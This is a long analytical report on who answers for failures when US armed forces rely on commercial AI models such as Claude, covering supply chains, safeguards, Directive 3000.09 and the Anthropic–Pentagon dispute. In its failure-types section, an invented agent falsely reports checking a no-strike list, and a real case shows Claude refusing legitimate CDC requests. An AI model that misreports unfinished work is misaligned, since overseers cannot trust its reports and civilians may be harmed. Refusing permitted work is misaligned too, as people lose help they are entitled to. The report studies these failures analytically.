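# Who answers for failures when armed forces depend on commercial AI models

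## How commercial models reach armed forces, and what accountability means

Armed forces have long used artificial intelligence for narrow tasks, such as picking out vehicles in drone video. Since 2024 the United States military has also used frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which civilian companies usually build. Analysts and staff officers use them to summarise intelligence, suggest plans and ask questions about battlefield data in ordinary language. Several organisations stand between the company that trains such a model and the officer who reads its output, and each controls a different part of the process. Who should answer for a failure depends a good deal on who could have prevented it, which in turn depends on how the model reached the military.

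### From developer to user

The best-documented case is Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. In November 2024, Anthropic arranged to offer Claude inside a system that is cleared for secret data and that the data-analysis contractor Palantir runs on Amazon's cloud (Axios, *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*, 2024). Much of what outsiders know about the arrangement comes from lawsuits. After Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, the Department of War (the Department of Defense until September 2025) declared the company a supply chain risk in early 2026. This designation excludes a supplier from sensitive procurement.

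The developer determines most of what a model can do and tends to do by training it, but the developer's control can end at delivery. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic hands Claude to the department or a prime contractor and afterwards cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what military users type. Anthropic also cannot patch the model as a software company patches a browser. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one entirely. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, warned in a March 2026 memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the government backed away from that claim in court.

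Other arrangements leave the developer with more control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, keeps OpenAI's own safeguards working and involves OpenAI staff with security clearances. A developer has the most control when it hosts the service itself. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable two of its newest models for every customer after the government put export controls on them. Anthropic could not have disabled a copy on a classified military network.

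The cloud provider runs the machines and can presumably stop them, which would make it one of the few parties able to switch off a deployed copy of a model. Cloud companies and the department tested each new Claude model before operational use, and Anthropic neither performed nor supervised those tests.

The integrator is next in the chain. It is the contractor that builds the model into a military system. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects language models to the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting. An explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, lists tools for analysing uploaded documents, building assistants with access to an organisation's data, and making new functions without writing code. An integrator can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its parameters,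 because the integrator shapes which data the model receives, which tools it can call and what standing instructions go with each question. It can also replace the model with a competitor's.

The department runs the military platform and decides who gets an account and what data goes in. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. For several years two agencies shared oversight. One produced the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. A March 2026 memo transferred the whole system to the AI office.

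The user sees the output but often little of what produced it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, CSIS notes, an operator selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. The language model has a more modest role. According to Scientific American, Claude could summarise information for the department but could not pull a trigger. Users are also starting to do some of the integrator's work. By spring 2026, Pentagon staff had created 100,000 agents (programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks) on the department's general AI portal.

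### Three layers of restriction

Developers limit what their models do in three ways, and each way depends on a different party's cooperation.

The developer first trains the model so that it tends to follow human intentions and decline certain requests. These tendencies are stored in the model's parameters, so every copy has them, though fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) can change them.

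In the second layer, separate programs, often called classifiers, check requests and answers while the model runs and may flag or block them. Developers call the technical safeguards around a model its safety stack. Whoever operates the servers decides whether the classifiers run and who sees the results. On the commercial version of Claude, classifiers can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers that the department has used since March 2025, a monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

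The usage policy, a contractual list of what customers may not do, comes last. By January 2026, the policy for the department's work was looser than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means or directly see how the military used the model.

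So the two prohibitions that Anthropic and the government fell out over depended on a promise and whatever reluctance the model had from its training. OpenAI keeps more of the second layer. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* quotes OpenAI, in its own summary of the contract, as retaining "full discretion over our safety stack". If that is accurate, OpenAI could block some uses that Anthropic could only prohibit, and it would find it harder to claim afterwards that it didn't know about them.

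### Four kinds of failure, and one that is disputed

"The AI got it wrong" can describe quite different events. Some invented examples help.

A staff officer asks an agent to check two hundred proposed targets against the no-strike list, which names hospitals and other places that forces must not attack. The connection to the list drops halfway through. The agent marks the remaining targets as checked, because its training rewarded work that looked finished. This is an **alignment failure** because training led the model to act against the intentions of those entitled to direct it.

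If an analyst uses a tool meant for foreign intelligence to compile files on protesters at home, and the model does as instructed, the failure is **misuse**. If the contractor's software gives the model last week's imagery with today's date on it, the model may work correctly and still place a convoy where there is none. That failure is an **integration error**. An officer who mistakes a list sorted by time to strike for one sorted by threat, and approves the top entry, has made an **operator error**.

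Real incidents will mix these. A model may also fail because it is not good enough at the task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company excluded lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably. On surveillance, Anthropic worried about something closer to an alignment failure, in which Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

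Telling the kinds of failure apart requires records of which model version ran, what it received and what it returned. The Claude arrangement split the evidence between the department, which can keep the prompts, and Anthropic, which cannot see them but knows most about how its training might have produced an odd result. Wei and Shu (2026) warn in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that an operator who depends on a supplier's documents may be unable to reconstruct why a model suppressed or refused something. They propose that the state keep its own logs of versions, prompts and human interventions. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but the proposed logs would supply what an investigator needs first.

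Even with perfect records, people would disagree about whether a refusal counts as a failure. If a model refuses an officer's lawful order, the developer may think it is working as intended, while the customer thinks it has broken down. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) reports that a senior administration official said it was unworkable to have Claude "unexpectedly block certain applications".

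The clearest recorded example is civilian. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The agency had the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the episode against the company, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits malicious or even negligent. Even if this was a procurement mistake, a disease agency got no answer to a legitimate question, and a general in the same position would hardly care that the safeguard had worked as designed.

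The disagreement is over the meaning of "those entitled to direct it". If a signed usage policy limits what the customer may ask, a refusal that follows those limits is not a malfunction, however inconvenient. Under an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a model for every purpose the law permits, the same refusal is a defect. In practice, a planner can also work around a refusal described in the contract, but not one that nobody foresaw.

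### How far the dependence goes

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial models, in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). At the start of the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. These counts come from officials and do not quite agree. Two days after the 1.7 million figure, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher one. Much of the use is office work.

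Maven is closer to combat. Officials said its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said that every US combatant command uses it and that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Defense One, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

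The attempt to remove Claude is better evidence of dependence than user counts, which measure popularity, because it shows how hard it was to leave. Until 2026 Claude was the only frontier model behind Maven's language functions. Michael conceded in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake. On 27 February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for departments that needed the time. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March Claude was still in use in operations against Iran, and that Stanley expected to need more than a month even to begin the transition. By 10 September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays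 a BBC report of the end of Claude's use on 5 October, later than planned because so many systems contained it.

Seven months is quick for military procurement but slow during a war. Staff had to remove each integration separately, and every replacement needed its own security approval. The department now has more suppliers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and five others as approved for classified networks, and Maven users have ChatGPT and Grok. The department now depends less on any single company but more on commercial models overall.

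Other militaries get commercial models through different supply chains. NATO has bought Maven, which puts an American integrator inside the alliance's command system. France has preferred a domestic supplier, and its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the Paris developer Mistral AI in January 2026. In 2024, researchers in China with links to the People's Liberation Army described a military question-answering tool they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to stop it because anyone can download and alter an open-weight model.

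### What differs from a weapon built to order

When a government orders a missile, it writes down what the missile must do. The contractor builds to that document and testers measure the result against it, so everyone has an agreed standard for identifying later malfunctions. Nobody wrote a military specification for the general-purpose models used in these systems. Evaluators instead give a model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. These tests only sample the model's behaviour and cannot cover every request that 100,000 users will think of. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

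Ownership has also changed. Stanley calls the department "a commercial-first organization" that will license software instead of owning it, and will adapt commercial models with its own data. The product therefore changes at the pace of a consumer market, and its maker has other customers and its own acceptable-use policy. Wei and Shu argue that a supplier can shape military decisions without formal authority, through built-in refusals, updates and the threat of withdrawal. Their warning about updates applies more to cloud services than to Claude Gov, whose deployed copies stay the same until someone replaces them. The threat of withdrawal applies to both, since even a model that doesn't change becomes outdated when its developer stops supplying new ones.

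Armed forces have bought ordinary commercial software, such as word processors, for decades. Unlike that software, an AI model can generate suggested courses of action for a targeting cell.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Being "responsible" for a failure can mean any of three things. **Accountability** means being obliged to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, such as a superior officer, an inspector or a committee of Congress. **Moral responsibility** means deserving blame. Most philosophers tie it to knowledge and control, so that people are to blame for what they could have foreseen and prevented. **Liability** means being legally answerable for harm, so that a court can order compensation or punishment.

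Accountability, blame and legal liability can easily fall on different people. Suppose that, after the agent falsely reported checking the no-strike list, a strike on one of the unchecked targets hits a clinic. The commander is accountable, because commanders must explain strikes to their superiors, but may deserve little blame if every test had shown the tool to be reliable. An engineer who knew that the model sometimes reported checks it hadn't made, and told no one, deserves a good deal of blame, but is outside the chain of command and doesn't have to explain anything to it. The patients' families might be unable to sue anyone, even if both the commander and the engineer behaved badly. Some writers fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. A long supply chain makes that fear more plausible, because it spreads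 knowledge and control over many people.

Accountability can also fail because outsiders do not know whom to ask. In autumn 2026 the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order to replace "AI" with "SI" in official language. Its redesigned website named two officials and dropped the rest. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was directing Maven. An anonymous source said that the colonel appointed that summer no longer held the post. "Who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail," said Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official. Somebody inside the department was presumably still formally responsible for the system, but the public and the soldiers who rely on it could not find out who.

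## The view that the armed forces alone should answer

The simplest way to assign responsibility in a long supply chain is to say that the person who uses a tool and the officers above that person must answer for what happens, regardless of who made the tool. The American government takes this position. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

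Officials who hold this view usually also claim that suppliers should have no say in how the armed forces use what they buy. Both claims rest on the principle that control and accountability belong together. If commanders must explain a strike, they have to be free to order it or call it off, and a company that will never have to explain it should not be able to interfere. But the same principle counts against making commanders answer for how a developer trains a model, which they do not control.

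### The case from democracy and command

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has been the most vocal advocate of this view. In February 2026 he called Anthropic's limits on Claude undemocratic, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He argued that Congress writes the laws and that no single company may add its own policies to them. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can summon a general or refuse to fund a war, but voters have no similar control over the people who write a company's usage policy.

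The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a more careful argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it may not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". The institute also told the federal appeals court in Washington that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. That court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in September (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The vote was two to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

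Thayer's point about embedding is harder to answer than Michael's point about democracy. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can refuse to sign them, and officials of an elected government had signed Anthropic's. But refusing becomes difficult once staff have built their work around a model. According to Fortune (2026), Michael described discovering how far the department relied on Anthropic as a shock. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir about the use of its AI in the raid. Anthropic may have thought this was an ordinary product question, but an officer planning the next raid could reasonably wonder whether the supplier would object.

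Michael's own examples concern divided command. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, a 2026 post by the military blogger CDR Salamander, transcribes part of an interview in which Michael compares Claude to an aircraft. He says Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the buyer where to fly. He also recalls asking Anthropic about a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves two minutes for an interception. By his account, the company replied that they could work it out by phone. He acknowledges that Anthropic later denied this, but says 20 people heard it. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the wider argument began with Golden Dome, the planned missile defence programme that would put American weapons in space.

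If Anthropic did give that answer, no commander could work with it. But the company could not watch or stop Claude on a classified network, so using the software would not have required a phone call. The realistic dangers were that the model might refuse, or that an officer might lose time worrying about a breach of contract. The aircraft comparison explains who chooses the destination, but not who answers for defects, since few people would hold a pilot responsible for a badly built wing.

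Michael's third argument is that the limits were unnecessary. CBS News reports that the Pentagon held that federal law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans and that the military's own policies already restrict fully autonomous weapons. "You have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael said. The argument is weaker for weapons than for surveillance, because the department can rewrite its own policies but cannot repeal a federal statute.

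He has not softened his position since. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic". The next day, Michael posted that the company was still a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*; Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### From argument to orders

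Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had already ordered much of this. In the strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), he gave the acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

The rest of the memorandum is mostly about speed, which bears just as much on who should answer. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that the department had to accept "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

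Hegseth announced in the memorandum that the armed forces would field imperfectly aligned models. He did not define alignment and may have meant something looser than a model acting against orders. Still, the memorandum supports the view that the armed forces should answer when a model misbehaves, to the extent that they knowingly took that risk. It would not excuse a developer that knew of a specific defect and did not disclose it, because the armed forces could not have accepted a risk they did not know about.

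The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

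Under Trump's memorandum, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. It includes no matching duty for a model that misidentifies a target. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum more broadly, as placing accountability for AI within the chain of command and not with an outside regulator. The memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a commander who breaches it answers only to superiors.

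### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Officials who say that policy already restricts autonomous weapons mean Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires designers of both to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

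This rule does not require a person to approve every strike, although it sounds as if it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American officials treat "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can change with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. Human judgment means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control, and American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The official who told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop was therefore at best describing practice, not a requirement. Allies use similarly flexible phrases. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for appropriate judgment and care with clear human responsibility.

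The directive's more specific provisions require that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's state and switch its functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask for further instructions. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Michael, the department's leading critic of supplier limits, holds one of the posts that must approve development.

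The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with supervised systems that defend an occupied base against a sudden or massed attack by drones or missiles. In his interview Michael asked Anthropic about a drone swarm attacking a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, which is close to the case that the directive exempts. American policy had already accepted that such defence could not wait for senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, but the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to tell Congress when this happens.

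It is hard to judge how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. That might mean nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to require review, or that officials had waived the requirement.

The larger gap for frontier models is that the directive applies only to weapon systems. Software that helps a weapon find or rank targets can count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. A language model that summarises intelligence reports for a planning cell probably does not, even if its summary determines which building goes on the target list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Until the department adopts a change like this, the policy that Michael cites in place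 of contractual limits will not cover many of the uses this report considers.

Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a revision, and on 23 September Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still treated the existing review as being in force. An unpublished revision may exist, but the secretary must by law notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

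### The argument from sovereignty

Wei and Shu reach a similar conclusion without relying on elections, so their argument would apply equally to an unelected government. They write about "decision sovereignty", a state's ability to keep authority over decisions that AI supports. They argue that the state should control which outputs may inform which actions and how tasks move between models and reviewers. It should also choose the model version, set the rules for refusals, keep the records and give final approval. They do not think a human in the loop is enough, because an officer may approve every action on a screen when a supplier has already determined which options appear there.

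A supplier can gain this influence without threatening anyone, as staff get used to what the dominant model does well and procurement teams adjust their expectations to match. Wei and Shu call this "normative drift through convenience", and it is the least visible of the risks they list.

Wei and Shu propose surrounding commercial models with layers that the state owns. The first labels incoming data by source and reliability. One or more models then produce summaries or options in a common format, so that the military can swap models. State-controlled software chooses the model for each task and a fallback if that model is unavailable. Another layer applies the military's own rules and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. An authorised person must approve anything consequential, and the state keeps its own logs so that it can return to an earlier version. Wei and Shu also suggest that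 buyers test whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. The department would have struggled to pass this test in early 2026, when Claude was Maven's only frontier model.

Being able to replace a model protects a military if the supplier withdraws, but it offers less protection if a model in use is wrong. Suppose a model drops the reports that contradict its first assessment and returns a fluent summary in the correct format. The summary could pass all the proposed checks, which cover confidence, context and rules. Comparing two models would catch some errors, but developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so two models may share a fault. Wei and Shu leave performance under enemy deception to future research.

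Someone also has to build the state's layers. Palantir currently supplies much of the software that connects models to military data, so an army could end up depending on an integrator instead of a developer. Wei and Shu's approach is also in some tension with Michael's position, because they would never let a model's output trigger a strike directly, and their human checkpoints take time that an officer with two minutes to stop a missile may not have.

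### Lawful use and reliable use

An "any lawful use" clause determines what a supplier may forbid, but gives the buyer no information about whether the model can do the job. When the agent in the earlier example falsely reported checking the no-strike list, the officer's request had been lawful and even conscientious, and no usage policy would have prohibited it. The Pentagon's formula, which assigns responsibility for lawful *use*, is of little help here because nobody used the agent unlawfully.

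The officer in that example could read the agent's report but could not inspect the training that made a false report likely. On paper, the directive addresses this by requiring weapons to rely on technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Frontier models do not meet that standard in any strong sense, and government lawyers have described them as black boxes. Even with full access to the training data, a commander would not know all the situations in which the model will misbehave.

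Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that pilots do not inspect the metal in a turbine blade either. Armed forces routinely use aircraft, missiles and vaccines that other people made, because testers have tried them in realistic conditions and certified what they can do. A commander does not need to see inside a model if someone can say how often it fails and at which tasks. Soldiers also have an obvious interest in weapons that work, and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who handled the last rewrite of the directive, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in its weapons.

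### Whether the department can test what it buys

The reply depends on the testing actually taking place. For weapons, the directive calls for realistic trials against an adaptive enemy and a search for unanticipated behaviour. After a software change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. These duties apply no matter who built the system, but they do not cover the office assistants and planning tools through which most military staff use frontier models.

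The armed forces would also struggle to test models in time. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a system based on machine learning can take longer than its provider needs to develop the next version. A good result for one version is also weak evidence about its successor, because small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Hegseth's target of 30 days from public release makes this worse. Testers would have to repeat their work for every new model, on a schedule that developers largely set for commercial reasons.

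Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review starts during development rather than at the end. This could work well for a contractor building a drone, but less well for a frontier AI developer, because most of its model training has no military purpose. Companies would also be free to ignore the advice.

The Pentagon's capacity to oversee weapons testing has also shrunk. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone independent of the buyers would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office sets the standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons, including tests after later changes, and approves the test plans for the largest programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half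 its previous size, citing redundant and non-essential work. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the amount of testing may not have fallen by half, but the cut reduced the number of people who check whether those tests are sound.

In his June memorandum, by contrast, Trump required testing and validation of AI across the national security agencies. He gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods and asked for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and make the department report incidents to Congress. The Barrier Removal Board can waive departmental policy but not a statute, so it could no longer waive those testing rules.

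If the department tested each model thoroughly and refused to field the ones that failed, it would have a fair claim to answer alone for how they performed, because it would control the most important decision even without understanding how the models work internally. It has not shown that it can test and reject models this way at the pace Hegseth wants. The armed forces also include many people who could be held responsible, and the official formula names the operator and the chain of command without saying how far up the chain responsibility goes. If a board in Washington waives a test and a captain then relies on the untested model, the captain will probably be the first to face an investigation. On the principle that accountability follows control, the board's members should also have to explain themselves, as should any developer that knew of a fault in the model and did not disclose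 it.

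## The view that developers should keep limits on military use

If a developer has to answer for faults it knew about, it has some claim to a say in how its model is used. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), made the best-known statement of this view in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, the day before Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. Amodei accepted that the department, not companies, makes military decisions. He supported foreign intelligence work and the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses. He refused two uses: fully autonomous weapons, because frontier models were not reliable enough to run them, and mass surveillance of Americans, because the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible.

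The first reason should weaken with time. Amodei said fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and Anthropic offered to help make them reliable, though he says the department did not accept. The second reason gets stronger as models improve, because better models make surveillance more effective.

### What the developer knows

A developer watches its model during training, tests it before release and then sees how its many customers use and misuse it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), for instance, drew on misuse in weapons development and surveillance that it had observed over the previous year. No single military customer has such a wide view. The Pentagon seems to agree. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes July 2025 agreements under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were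 to supply "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers future models might bring.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favour risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent assessment. Her objection is a reason to doubt what a developer says about its model, even if the developer knows the model well. A company could call a use unreliable because it dislikes that use, or reliable because the contract is worth up to $200 million.

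The developer also knows the model's tendencies better than it knows the mission. It cannot tell how old the imagery is or whether the officer has a second source, and on a classified network it may not see the questions users ask the model. Its knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to make it warn the military than to let it forbid a use. If a developer tells a general that its model misidentifies one vehicle in fifty, the general may still be the better judge of whether that is accurate enough for a given task. To justify a ban, the developer needs another argument, for example that the people near the target never agreed to the risk and that a company should not sell a product that imposes it on them. Amodei came close to this argument when he said Anthropic would not knowingly supply something that endangered American troops and civilians.

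### Surveillance that the law allows

Michael said that federal law already forbids surveillance, but Amodei gave an example that this answer does not cover. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and large collections used to be of limited use because somebody had to read them. A model can combine the records into a profile of any person, and can do so for millions of people. Buying the records is still lawful now that such profiling is easy, so an "any lawful use" clause would seem to permit the profiling.

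This is the stronger half of Amodei's case because people can accept it without trusting Anthropic's tests. Legislators wrote the rules before such models existed, so they can hardly have chosen this result, and Amodei notes that members of both parties object to the purchases. Both points weaken the possible objection that a company should respect Congress's choice to leave the practice legal.

A similar argument about weapons does not depend on reliability. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) treats a human in the kill chain as a protection for democracy. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government whose weapons need no soldiers has less reason to worry about refusal, however reliable those weapons are.

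### How the policies loosened

Anthropic's competitors had meanwhile been relaxing their rules. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" use outright until January 2024, when it dropped the phrase but kept its bans on developing weapons and harming people. A spokesperson told Fox News that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. That is a plausible reason to narrow a ban, but the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists only clearer wording and more service-specific guidance for that month, and does not mention the removal of a military ban.

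In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, but kept the ban on military use in Llama's terms for everyone else. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge, made when it withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance.

Anthropic kept its general rules and made exceptions to them. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from June 2024, allowed selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as finding covert influence campaigns. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* still publicly barred government customers from using Claude for weapons, domestic surveillance or "malicious cyber operations". Yet by January the department's own terms allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic may not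 have counted authorised attacks as malicious, but anyone relying on the public page would have had a poor idea of what the military could do. In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic offered to drop every restriction except the two Amodei defended, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### Where each company stands now

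OpenAI and Anthropic now both have strict public policies and can grant exceptions to them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version effective 12 November 2026, lets the company tailor its limits for a government customer if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI's policy, in force since 20 November, refers military customers to a separate set of principles that the company published in July. The best public description of Google's classified work is a second-hand account, Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

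| Company | Rule for ordinary customers | Terms for military customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No weapons development, procurement or use; no national security work without OpenAI's approval | No mass domestic surveillance; no use of force without "appropriate human judgment"; some targeting work possible after closer review |
| Anthropic | No weapons design, targeting software or battlefield management | Set by contract; in 2026 Anthropic insisted on bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |
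| Google | General AI principles, without the old weapons and surveillance pledge | Lawful military uses, reportedly excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons; text unpublished |
| Meta | Terms for Llama 4 (2025) prohibit military and warfare use | American national security agencies and their contractors may use Llama |

OpenAI's principles rely on the word "appropriate" as heavily as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does. They require people to decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, where, for how long and under what constraints, but they do not require a human decision on each action. In February OpenAI had said its technology would not be used to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls that restriction consistent with the new principles, which also cover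 the company's existing work for the Pentagon. Anyone who took the February wording literally may be surprised to read that targeting is "not categorically disallowed". The main requirement the principles add to those in the directive is a review by OpenAI itself.

Some Google staff do not trust its limits. The researcher Alex Turner left its AI laboratory, DeepMind, and published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an account of trying to stop the Pentagon deal from inside. Turner accuses powerful people and institutions of dropping their ethical promises under pressure, while DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted that the company's principles "haven't changed". Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over military contracts already in force. The resignations are evidence of distrust among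 people who know the company well, but they are not evidence that it has breached its limits.

### Contractual bans and safety stacks compared

A company can enforce a limit through its contract or with software that checks what the customer does. In February, OpenAI presented its use of such software as an advantage and criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies.

If a military unit breaks a developer's contractual ban, the developer finds out only when the customer, a contractor or a journalist tells it. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. Any such use was probably not a violation, because using Claude to help identify targets would not have breached either of Anthropic's bans as long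 as people made the decisions. But the company would not have known about a real violation either.

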